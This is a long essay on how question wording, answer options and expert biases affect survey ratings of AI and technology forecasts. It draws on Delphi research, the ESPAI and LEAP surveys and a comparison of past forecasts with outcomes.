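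The military study had to deal with this ambiguity, and it notes that a technology forecast can refer to a component, a finished system or what the system lets its users do. Many of the original forecasts were also conditional, for example that a technology might become available if some line of research made enough progress. The study replaced these with plain assertions that the technology would be available by 2020, which made them easier to assess but also much bolder. Someone who gives the research a 40% chance of succeeding, and the technology a 90% chance of following if it does, would probably accept the conditional forecast but would give the plain assertion only a 36% chance.

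A change in wording from "feasible" to "achieved" makes two surveys of AI researchers harder to compare. The first ESPAI, in 2016, asked when milestones would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach them within a year if it chose to. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, report a 2019 survey that asked when the milestones would be achieved and made public. They changed the wording because outsiders can check a public achievement more easily than a secret or unused ability.

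Nobody can achieve a milestone before it is feasible, so a person's date for "achieved" should never be earlier than their date for "feasible". If the 2019 date for "achieved" is earlier than the 2016 date for "feasible", the 2019 date for "feasible" must also be earlier than the 2016 one, so researchers have come to expect the milestone sooner. If the 2019 date for "achieved" is later, the researchers may have become more pessimistic, or they may only have allowed time for somebody to do the work and publish it.

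For 13 of the 18 milestones, the 2019 date was earlier despite the harder wording. The date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds moved later by about two years, which could be due to the wording alone. Zhang and colleagues say an earlier date makes it certain that researchers' beliefs have changed. Harder wording can't explain an earlier date, but chance might explain some of the shift, because the main 2019 sample consisted of newly recruited researchers and each milestone received only 36.5 forecasts on average. Whether the differences were statistically significant depended on the test.

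Repeated ratings would have the same asymmetry. If a researcher changed "feasible" to "achieved" between ratings and fewer people answered "too ambitious", the researcher could conclude that expectations had moved forward, but could conclude very little if more people gave that answer.

People can also accept a vague threshold that they would reject if it were defined precisely. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said they believed in it to the extent of allowing radicals to hold meetings and express their views to the community. The second question defines freedom of speech more fully, but "radicals" is also a loaded word, so the definition may not account for the whole drop. Similarly, many engineers might accept that AI will "handle software projects" by 2030 but object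 when they learn that this includes talking to the client.

### What Delphi studies found about wording

Adding detail to a statement makes it longer, which can reduce agreement about it. *The Construction of Delphi Event Statements* (Salancik, Wenger and Helfer, 1971) examined how statement length affected agreement in a Delphi survey about uses of computers. Panellists agreed most closely on dates when the statements were 20 to 25 words long. Short statements probably left too much open to interpretation, and long ones gave people too many details to disagree about. People who knew an application well needed fewer words to reach agreement. Experts agreed very closely on statements of moderate length but hardly at all on long ones.

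Agreement is a limited measure of how good a statement is, because people can agree on a date while picturing different things, and they can all be wrong. The evidence also comes from a single survey on one subject. Thirty years later, Rowe and Wright knew of no other study of question wording in Delphi research.

*Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys* (Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues, 2021), a later and much larger study, analysed 32,000 observations. These came from 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts from more than 50 countries, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *meta study on the delphi method published*. Abstract language and long questions each led to less extreme answers that varied less between experts.

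The two studies seem to disagree about long statements, which reduced agreement in the first and variation in the second. This is possibly because Salancik and his colleagues looked at dates, which have no safe middle value, whereas people answering on a scale can choose an answer near its centre when they are unsure what a question means. In the three-option rating, the centre is "about right". If experts choose it when they are unsure, a long or abstract forecast will collect extra "about right" answers, and a researcher could mistake confusion for support. However, Markmann and colleagues didn't study this format, and Andersen (2023), in *Constructing Delphi statements for technology foresight*, concludes from a systematic review that researchers still know too little about how respondents understand Delphi statements.

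Rowe and Wright advise survey writers to define terms briefly, leave out irrelevant information and avoid emotive words. They also recommend balanced phrasing, because people respond differently to "60 percent will survive" and "40 percent will die". Similarly, "AI will complete 80% of projects" may sound more ambitious than "AI will fail at one project in five", although the threshold is the same. Stating both the success and failure rates would avoid favouring either impression.

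Mentioning benefits may also affect a statement's rating. In a later Delphi study of computer applications, Salancik (1973) compared panellists' dates with the reasons they gave. The more feasible, useful and affordable they considered an application, the earlier they expected it, and the three kinds of reason mattered about equally. He didn't vary the wording of the statements, but his result suggests that a forecast that mentions benefits and omits costs could get fewer "too ambitious" answers.

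### Whose forecast is it, and what came before?

Respondents may trust a forecast more than an anonymous one if they see that it comes from a respected research group, and may discount it as marketing if it comes from a company that sells AI. Either way, they are partly rating the forecaster. No experiment seems to have compared people's ratings of the same technology forecast with and without its author's name.

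Delphi experiments offer some indirect evidence, because participants see what the group thinks. Mulgrave and Ducanis found that more dogmatic participants changed their answers more between rounds than others did. They suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and use the group's median when there is no obvious one. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people changed their forecasts more after seeing the group's average than after reading other members' reasons. But people who saw neither also changed more than those who read reasons, so the average can't have caused all of the movement. When people changed their forecasts after reading reasons, the forecasts tended to become more accurate.

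The most direct test of labeling a hint as an expert's used language models instead of people. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that hints attributed to an expert forecaster shifted the models' answers on all 12 questions that included them. Hints had no clear effect in 11 cases, and 6 of these involved questions about lengths of time, which made up only 7 of the 42 questions. Neither result is good evidence about how engineers would respond.

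A researcher can leave the name out, or show it to a random half of the panel and compare the ratings. The comparison needs a large panel. If a researcher splits fifty engineers into two groups of 25, and their answers vary as much as in the panel described earlier, the two balances would have to differ by about 37 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. The same calculation applies to any comparison of two wordings.

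The order of the statements could affect their ratings for two reasons. The target date in one statement may act as an anchor for the next, just as an unrelated number from a wheel affected people's estimates about the United Nations. One statement may also change how ambitious the next one seems. A forecast that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2030 may sound modest after one that AI will do all human work by then, but bold after one that AI will write slightly better emails.

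There is also little direct evidence on the effect of order. ESPAI listed specific jobs before its question about all occupations, which may have affected the answers, but nobody has tested this separately from the wording. Rowe and Wright warn that when forecasters give their median first, it can anchor the other points on their curve and make the range too narrow. Randomizing the order for each respondent prevents one sequence from affecting the whole panel in the same way, although it doesn't remove the effect from any individual's answers. The researcher can then check for an order effect by comparing a statement's ratings when it came first with its ratings when it came later.

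### Rewriting a flawed statement

The following invented forecast has most of these faults:

> According to leading experts, powerful AI agents will be able to handle entire software projects by 2030 and will have replaced most programmers.

The researcher first deletes "according to leading experts" and "powerful", because they encourage respondents to defer to the forecaster and add nothing that could turn out true or false. The researcher then makes the claim about programmers a separate statement, because it depends on employers, wages and demand for software as well as on AI. The remaining statement is "AI agents will be able to handle entire software projects by 2030".

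"Will be able to" should then give way to something observable. Here the researcher chooses success in a published test. "Entire software projects" could mean an afternoon's work or a year's, and one success or routine success, so the statement also needs a length and a success rate. Finally, "by 2030" could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, which is a difference of a year. The revised version is 25 words long:

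> By the end of 2030, an AI system will have completed at least 80% of month-long software projects in a published test without human help.

A short note below it can define the remaining terms:

> A month-long project takes an experienced engineer who is new to the code about 167 working hours. The test must include at least twenty such projects. People may write the instructions but may not help after the work begins.

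The note brings the total to 64 words, well beyond the length at which Salancik and his colleagues found the most agreement. Nobody seems to have tested whether putting definitions in a separate note avoids the problems of a long statement. The researcher could try both versions on a few engineers and ask them to explain in their own words what would make the forecast true.

An engineer's rating can change at each stage of this rewriting even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she uses cut-offs of 25% and 75%. She gives the original statement at most a 4% chance, because that is her probability that AI will have replaced most programmers, and answers "too ambitious". She takes the shortened version to mean that an AI agent will complete at least one project, gives it a 95% chance and answers "not ambitious enough". For the final version, she thinks there is a 75% chance that some system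 could pass the test by the end of 2030 and, if one can, an 80% chance that somebody will have run the test and published the result. Multiplying these gives 60%, so she answers "about right".

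## How do the answers on offer change the result?

If a questionnaire offers only "too ambitious" and "not ambitious enough", an engineer who would have answered "about right" has to choose one of them. This changes the result even though the forecast and the engineers' beliefs are the same.

### With and without a middle answer

Survey researchers usually test the effect of a middle answer with a *split-ballot* experiment, in which only a random half of respondents see it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran several of these in the United States in the 1970s. One of their questions, on whether the penalties for using marijuana should be stricter, less strict or about the same, has much the same form as a three-option rating. Offering the middle answer typically raised the share who gave it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken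 a side, especially those without strong feelings. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six more split-ballot tests, in which many more people again gave a neutral answer when they were offered one.

These experiments gave different results for the other answers. Schuman and Presser found that the ratio between the two outer answers usually stayed about the same, as if the middle answer drew from both sides in proportion to their size. George Bishop concluded from his own experiments in 1987 that this isn't always so. People who choose the middle answer when it's offered don't necessarily divide between the outer answers in the same way as everyone else when it isn't offered.

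There is good reason to expect Bishop's result with forecasts. In the panel of fifty, thirty engineers answered "too ambitious", fifteen "about right" and five "not ambitious enough", so the ratio of the outer answers is six to one. If the fifteen had to take sides and divided in the same ratio, thirteen would answer "too ambitious" and two "not ambitious enough". But under the basic rule, the fifteen are the engineers whose central dates lie close to the target, some just before and some just after. The bell curve fitted to the panel's answers puts about nine after the target and six before it, so the whole panel would divide 39 to 11, or about three and a half to one. A researcher who dropped the middle answer between two surveys could easily mistake the lower ratio for a shift towards earlier dates.

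Some survey researchers consider the middle answer an easy way out for people who don't want to take sides, while others think a survey can't measure opinions accurately without it. An experiment in the 1992 Eurobarometer supports keeping it. It asked people whether they agreed with statements about science and technology, and offering a middle answer reduced random error in their responses without making them a less valid measure of attitudes. The case for a middle answer is stronger in a forecast rating, because respondents who accept the forecast have no other way to say so.

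### Which answer comes first?

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the order of the answers separately. People tend to favour answers near the top of a list when they read it, and the last ones when they hear it read aloud, because those are freshest in their memory. Bishop found that more people chose the middle answer when it came last than when it came between the other two.

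A common explanation is *satisficing*, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. It is more likely when a question is hard to understand, when people have to search their memory, or when they struggle to match their view to one of the answers. A forecast rating can be difficult in all of these ways. An engineer rating her twentieth forecast of the afternoon may read "too ambitious", think of one obstacle and tick that box without considering the other answers. But satisficing is less common among people who have strong cognitive skills or want to think carefully, which should describe most expert panels.

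Nobody seems to have measured how the order of the answers affects ratings of technology forecasts. A researcher can keep the order from pushing everyone's answers in the same direction by showing "too ambitious" first to a random half of the panel and "not ambitious enough" first to the other half, with "about right" in the middle both times.

### Offering "don't know"

Many people will give an opinion on something they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, which hardly any of them could have heard of. About three in ten gave an opinion when the question didn't mention that they might not have one, compared with about one in ten when it did. Experts rating forecasts in their own field should do better, but "AI" covers many fields, and a specialist in computer vision may know little about long software projects.

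People who choose "about right" because they have no opinion can make the panel's expected date look closer to the forecast than it is. Suppose six of the fifteen engineers who called the 2030 forecast "about right" had no opinion. If they had been able to answer "don't know", the other 44 would have split into 30 "too ambitious", 9 "about right" and 5 "not ambitious enough". The Carlson–Parkin method would then put the expected date 2.29δ after the target instead of 1.49δ. If δ is two years, the expected date moves from the end of 2033 to the summer of 2035.

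The drawback of offering "don't know" is that it also lets people who have a view avoid working it out. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* notes that people may choose "don't know" or a middle answer for many reasons, and that researchers still disagree about some aspects of offering them. An engineer who gives a forecast a 45% chance but isn't sure what "ambitious" means here might tick "don't know", and the survey would lose some useful information about her view.

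### Three scenarios for 2030

Forecasting surveys can also offer descriptions of the future as answers. The best-documented dispute about such answers concerns the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress in AI by the end of 2030 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Panellists weighed these scenarios against one another instead of rating a single forecast, but they too had only three categories for a very wide range of beliefs.

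Each scenario was several paragraphs long and covered many abilities. In the slow scenario, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". In the moderate one, it is "an effective collaborator", and in the rapid one, it can compete with and surpass the best human minds.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can handle about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can handle almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
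| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to things like solar cells, with human assistants | Years of work shrink to months, weeks or days |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, about as fast as most people and without help | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |
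| Cars | None can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

The instructions answered some questions that a one-sentence forecast leaves open. Panellists were to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. An ability counted if some AI system had it at a reasonable cost, no higher than the pay of a human professional working for the same time, and typically at least as reliably as such a person. Panellists who disagreed with the definitions, or who expected slow progress in some abilities and faster progress in others, were still to choose "which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views".

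The experts answered a less direct question: what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress"? The institute plans to put the choice to the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

### Is "slow" slow enough?

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a few days after the report appeared, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. The writer thought this scenario described artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it, and complained that panellists could not choose "none of these". The writer would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI stagnates until 2031 or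 improves only modestly.

Calling the slow scenario AGI is an exaggeration, since its AI rarely solves hard scientific problems and needs help with a dishwasher. But it includes abilities that informed people doubted would arrive by 2030. The post notes that forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, expected a reliable household robot only in mid-2032. Murphy and colleagues made the scenario sound less demanding than it was by summarising it in their report as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", with few improvements in capabilities, which is roughly what the critic wanted the lowest scenario to be.

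Defenders of the question replied that panellists had to pick the *best* match. Someone who expected AI to stagnate could still answer "slow", because the other two scenarios were even further from that view. One of the report's authors agreed in the comments, adding that the question wasn't meant to cover the extremes and that a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. Other questions in the survey did allow very low forecasts. For example, panellists could give most of their probability to AI mattering no more by 2040 than a leading brand of windscreen wipers, or forecast almost no improvement on a mathematics test.

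The reply shows that everyone had a valid answer, but a valid answer can still be hard to interpret. People who expect stagnation, exactly the slow scenario or a little more than that would all choose "slow", so we can't tell from the 28% how much support there was for stagnation. A rating of "too ambitious" has the same limitation.

The reply also doesn't rule out that the scenarios changed what panellists expected. In a German experiment in 1985, Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One list of answers ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and another from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Of those given the lower list, 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of those given the higher one. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was normal.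 In the same way, a panellist who sees that the researchers describe coffee-making robots as "slow" progress might conclude that well-informed people expect at least that much, and raise their own forecast.

This effect may be weaker among AI experts, who have more to go on than the list of answers. It also doesn't seem to be universal. A later experiment with 4,679 members of the German Internet Panel used questions about personality to test whether people treat the middle of a scale as typical, and found only a minor effect. About half of LEAP's average forecast went to the middle scenario, which could reflect bias or a real expectation of moderate progress. As the critic argued, nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. To measure this, a researcher would have to give a random half of the panel a list with a stagnation scenario at the bottom and compare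 the answers. The report's author said that LEAP was already testing the effects of framing and would publish more on them.

Some people thought the slow scenario too advanced, but according to the author, some panellists thought AI had already reached it in 2025. Another commenter found this "crazy", given everything the scenario required. People may have concentrated on different parts of the scenario, and AI has progressed faster on some parts than on others. For example, the 35% success rate that OpenAI estimated in October 2026 for research tasks of four to eight hours is fairly close to the slow scenario's standard for software, but it doesn't measure progress on robots that load dishwashers.

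### A share of the vote is not a probability

The original report also described the results as probabilities. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, when panellists had forecast the share of the panel that would vote for it. The critic added this objection to the post ten days after the report came out. The blogger titotal made the same argument, raised it with the institute and later published a full explanation of the error.

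Two imaginary panellists illustrate the difference. Ines is certain that in 2030 the panel will vote 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. Jonas is certain that the vote will be unanimous, and he gives slow a 28% chance of winning, moderate 49% and rapid 23%. If both report the average share they expect for each scenario, they enter the same three numbers. But Jonas thinks rapid has a 23% chance of coming first, and Ines thinks it has none.

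Most people's beliefs will be somewhere in between. Suppose a panellist gives a 90% chance to a future that is plainly moderate, in which 10% of the panel would nevertheless vote for rapid. She gives the other 10% to a future that is plainly rapid, in which 80% would vote for it. The share she should expect is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%,

although she gives the rapid scenario only a 10% chance. Unlikely scenarios tend to look more probable in such forecasts, because some people will vote for them whatever happens. Likely scenarios tend to look less probable for the same reason.

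LEAP's question was also unclear about whether people should give the average share they expect or the most likely one. The critic illustrated the difference with a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to either 0% or 100%, so someone who sees a 49% chance of an eruption could answer 49%, the average, or 0%, the most likely figure.

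The institute asked indirectly because no measurement can show which scenario came true, so a direct probability could never be scored. A vote in 2030 will produce a definite result, which the institute can use to reward accurate forecasts. Making clear that the results concern the best match isn't enough to justify calling them probabilities, though the report's author at first thought it was. Ines and Jonas would still enter the same numbers despite having very different beliefs about which scenario will match best.

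By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its forum post about it. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction changed only how the results were described, since panellists had already answered, and it didn't address the objection to the slow scenario.

### How later surveys used the scenarios

Researchers kept using the three scenarios, sometimes with a different question. One survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, run from October 2025 to February 2026, reported the answers as probabilities. The experts' median probabilities were 30% for the slow scenario, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid. LEAP's experts gave new forecasts in February and March 2026, with medians of about 24%, 50% and 20%.

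The answers also varied more outside LEAP. For the slow scenario, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 18% to 60% in the other survey and from about 12% to 31% in LEAP. The narrower range would fit with LEAP's experts again forecasting votes, because even a person who is sure of one scenario will expect some colleagues to choose another and so should avoid extreme numbers. But the surveys also differed in who took part and when, and either difference could explain the gap.

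In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI existed. The median expert answered 80%. This can be read as a probability because it refers to a single event, the panel reaching that majority. But the majority could form years after AGI is developed, or never form if people keep raising their standards.

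The institute then asked when the majority would form, if it ever did. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that no majority will form this century. For someone who gave exactly these answers, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the probability assuming a majority does form reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which would be around 2057. A headline saying that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050 would therefore be about seven years too early.

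Panellists in the same wave also estimated when the rapid scenario would come about, and could give a date well after 2030. In the next wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers, they estimated how likely various harms would be if particular scenarios came about. Forecasters don't have to choose between scenarios when one is used as a condition, so the lack of a stagnation scenario matters less. But they still have to picture the same bundle of abilities, and may disagree about which of those abilities would cause the harm.

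### When the capability already exists

The LEAP panellists who thought AI had already reached the slow scenario would have had a similar problem with a three-option rating. If a forecast says a capability will exist by the end of 2030 and a respondent thinks it exists now, "not ambitious enough" is the closest answer. But someone who expects the capability in 2028 should give the same answer. The respondent who thinks it already exists might even choose "about right" if they read 2030 as a deadline, since in their view the statement will certainly be true by then.

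The opinion that AGI already exists is no longer rare. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. If the 103 were a random sample of the field, the 95% interval for "already exists" would run from about 14% to 30%. The respondents were a mixed group who had published papers or preprints on AI, and 44% of them were in Europe.

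Suppose Cybernews had instead asked them to rate the forecast that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, and everyone had answered "about right" if the forecast was within a year of their own estimate. The 23 who thought AGI already existed and the 25 who expected it within two years would have answered "not ambitious enough". The 20 who expected it in three to five years would mostly have answered "about right". Even if the remaining 35 had all answered "too ambitious", the balance would have been +12.6 points, and the group would have seemed to expect AGI earlier than the forecast. Leaving out the 23 who thought AGI already existed, and so were not predicting anything, would have reversed the balance to −12.5 points.

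Those 23 may have disagreed with the rest mainly about what counts as AGI. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. That definition is open to interpretation, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes the "already exists" answers as a sign of continuing disagreement over the definition. When the survey asked about superintelligence, which it defined as far exceeding the best human experts in many fields, only 5.9% said it already existed.

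Industry leaders have been even less precise. In September 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

LEAP's eighth wave used a much stricter definition. It required a commercially available AI system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date of 2050 is for the year when most panellists would agree that such a system existed. One survey therefore found that more than a fifth of AI researchers thought AGI had arrived, while the median forecast in another, within six months of it, was about 25 years away. The surveys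 asked different people, but their definitions differ so much that both groups could hold much the same view of current AI.

An "already achieved" answer would separate respondents who think the capability exists from those who expect it soon. The researcher could then ask the first group which system they had in mind, to learn whether they knew of a result that others had missed or had set a lower threshold. Like a middle answer, though, it might attract people who would never have volunteered it. Some of Cybernews's 22.3% may have ticked "already exists" because it was listed, and only a split-ballot test could show how many.

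## Do experts call forecasts too ambitious too often?

If most of a panel call a forecast too ambitious, the panel may be pessimistic, or the forecast may be too ambitious. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects public predictions about meat grown from animal cells. By January 2022, the deadlines had passed for 90 predictions about when such meat would be on the market. Ten had come true and the other 80 had been too optimistic, so an expert who had rated all 90 "too ambitious" would have been right about 80 of them.

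Experts call forecasts "too ambitious" too often only if they say it about forecasts that later come true. To test this, a researcher would need experts' ratings of many forecasts and the eventual outcomes, and nobody seems to have published such data. The existing evidence is less direct. Some studies examine what makes experts' forecasts more or less optimistic, and others compare experts' dates, probabilities and predicted scores with what happened.

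### Being close to the technology

Specialists know a technology's obstacles best, but many have spent their careers trying to overcome them. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, looked for the effect of this involvement in national Delphi surveys of technology from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998). Participants who rated their own expertise higher were more optimistic, and experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy thinks top specialists underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it. The bias was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones.

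According to *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy*, the Austrian survey deliberately drew on people involved in developing the technologies, partly to coordinate their expectations and decisions. Panels of experts wrote the questions in seven fields, and the survey ended with 1,127 responses.

Tichy's paper appeared only four years after the Austrian survey, so few of the survey's questions can have been settled by then. The paper mainly shows that specialists were more hopeful than other experts, and they may sometimes have had good reason to be. But if the same pattern holds for forecast ratings, a panel of leading specialists will answer "too ambitious" less often than a broader panel.

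Even a modest bias would change the shares noticeably. Suppose enthusiasm had made everyone in the panel of fifty expect the capability a year earlier. With a two-year tolerance band, the share answering "too ambitious" would have fallen from 60% to about 50%, while "about right" would have risen from 30% to about 35% and "not ambitious enough" from 10% to about 15%. The size of the shift is invented, but a reader who saw only the shifted answers could not detect it.

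### Hopes and fears

People also tend to expect what they want. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies in which participants estimated how likely developments were. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they found desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to those they found undesirable. The gap shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

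Some of the gap may be justified, because people put money and effort into things they want, which makes those things more likely to happen. A participant may also come to like a development because it seems inevitable. But Ecken and colleagues worry most about panels whose members all want the same outcome, since their errors don't cancel out when a researcher averages the answers.

In a three-option rating, this bias would make people less likely to rate a forecast "too ambitious" if they want it to come true. Suppose someone with cut-offs of 25% and 75% would give a forecast a 20% chance if she didn't care about the outcome. If her hopes raise this to 30%, her answer changes from "too ambitious" to "about right". A programmer who dreads the same development might underestimate its chances. Unlike the use of "ambitious" to express approval, this bias changes what respondents expect, so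 a clearer question won't remove it.

Some people forecast early dates for technology they fear, so wishful thinking can't explain every early forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he was "scared, sad, and angry" when he concluded in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably begin in 2027. People who fear a technology may pay closer attention to signs of progress, or may choose to work on it because they already expect it soon. Either way, the most worried experts would be the least likely to answer "too ambitious", the opposite of what the Delphi studies would lead us to expect.

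The same post on cultured meat shows how hard it is to identify the motive. One commenter suggested wishful thinking, because many people in the field regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe. Another thought the predictions were meant to attract money, staff and press coverage, so the forecasters may not have believed them. A former cultured-meat scientist blamed technical problems that were harder than most people knew. These are informed guesses, and all of them could be partly right.

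### The risk of looking gullible

Experts who worry about their reputations may prefer to doubt forecasts. An engineer who accepts a forecast that later fails can look as if she fell for a company's marketing, while a colleague who dismissed it looks sensible. If the forecast comes true, the colleague can say that nobody could have known.

Asterisk offers a theory of this kind to explain the answers to ESPAI. Researchers may choose a date that sounds supportive of their field without making them sound like "a rosy-eyed optimist who expects miracles". The theory builds on Platt's Law, which says that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers' dates would have moved six years later if they always named the same number of years from the present, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. The median shift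 across 32 milestones was three years.

That is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that anyone was protecting a reputation. Researchers who had no clear view might choose a comfortably distant date even if no one else would see their answer, and others may have learned something between 2016 and 2022 that made a milestone look harder. The two surveys also had mostly different respondents.

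Some anecdotes also describe people discounting hype. In January 2026 the editor of a Japanese technology site, 一色 (Isshiki), admitted in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that he had at first thought the excitement about ChatGPT overblown, and only later saw ChatGPT as a turning point. He suggests that people who know a technology well see each advance as a continuation of existing methods, and so miss its importance. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress that AI would make on unsolved problems in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", in effect rating it "too ambitious". According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

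One bad call by a well-known sceptic doesn't show that experts habitually make the same mistake. Protecting a reputation doesn't always mean being cautious, since a founder who is raising money may lose more by sounding doubtful than by missing a date. No experiment appears to have measured how the pressure to sound cautious or confident affects ratings of technology forecasts.

### Who chooses to answer?

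Even if every respondent is unbiased, the people who respond may differ from those who don't. Asterisk gives ESPAI's response rate as 21% in 2016, and by 2024 it had fallen to 10%. Suppose 15% of a field answer a rating question and 60% of them call the forecast too ambitious. Those people make up 9% of the field, so the true share could be anywhere from 9%, if no nonrespondents agree with them, to 94%, if all nonrespondents do. The real figure is unlikely to be near either limit, but the survey data alone can't rule them out.

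A smaller difference in willingness to answer can still distort the result. If a field were evenly divided on whether a forecast is too ambitious, but the people who accept it were twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they find the subject more exciting, only one third of the replies would be "too ambitious". If the sceptics were twice as likely to reply, two thirds would be.

Two surveys from around the beginning of 2025 show how much the choice of respondents can matter. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 took part. Some professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73%, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers who answered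 ESPAI in December 2024 gave the same milestone an even chance by 2042. A forecast of such machines by 2036 would have looked not ambitious enough to the typical AI Digest respondent and too ambitious to the typical ESPAI one. ESPAI sampled authors at leading conferences, while the AI Digest's respondents were readers who follow AI forecasts for interest. The two surveys also asked their questions and combined the answers differently.

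Published forecasts may be more optimistic than the field as a whole. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whose reaction appears in the cultured-meat post, suspects that pessimists rarely publish predictions, because they think a technology is impossible or irrelevant, or are too unsure of its timing to name a date. A three-option rating may reduce this bias, since doubters can choose "too ambitious" without naming a date.

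### How forecasts about AI have turned out

The verdict of "just right" in Asterisk came from comparing the dates forecast in the 2016 ESPAI with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six later. About half of the milestones had neither happened nor fallen due. Only one, beating the best human players of Angry Birds, had not been reached by the date that researchers were 90% sure of.

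The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones were met earlier than their median forecast dates, and none were met on time or later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so early. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed, and the three judges who assessed the milestones ruled that it met five of them. The respondents' median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the judges agreed that the program Pluribus had reached that level in 2019.

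Respondents in these surveys gave dates rather than rating forecasts, but their dates imply how many would have called a forecast too ambitious. Under the basic rule, if the median date is later than the end of the tolerance band, at least half of the respondents must answer "too ambitious". The table applies this rule to the typical respondent with a one-year band. The last row uses the date Todd gives from the 2024 round.

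| Forecast statement | Survey | Median date | Typical rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a good high-school history essay by 2023 | 2016 | 2023 | About right | Achieved by 2023 |
| The same | 2022 | 2025 | Too ambitious | Achieved by 2023 |
| AI writes Python code for simple algorithms by 2021 | 2016 | 2026 | Too ambitious | Achieved in 2021 |
| AI beats the best Angry Birds players by 2020 | 2016 | 2020 | About right | Not achieved by 2023 |
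| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics by 2026 | 2024 | About 2054 | Too ambitious | Achieved in 2026 |

The essay milestone is the most instructive because respondents in 2022 had six more years of evidence yet would have given the worse rating. Asterisk also found that the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the order in which it did, at 0.1 to 0.2. The dates were in the wrong order as well as too late, so moving them all a few years earlier would not have fixed the forecasts.

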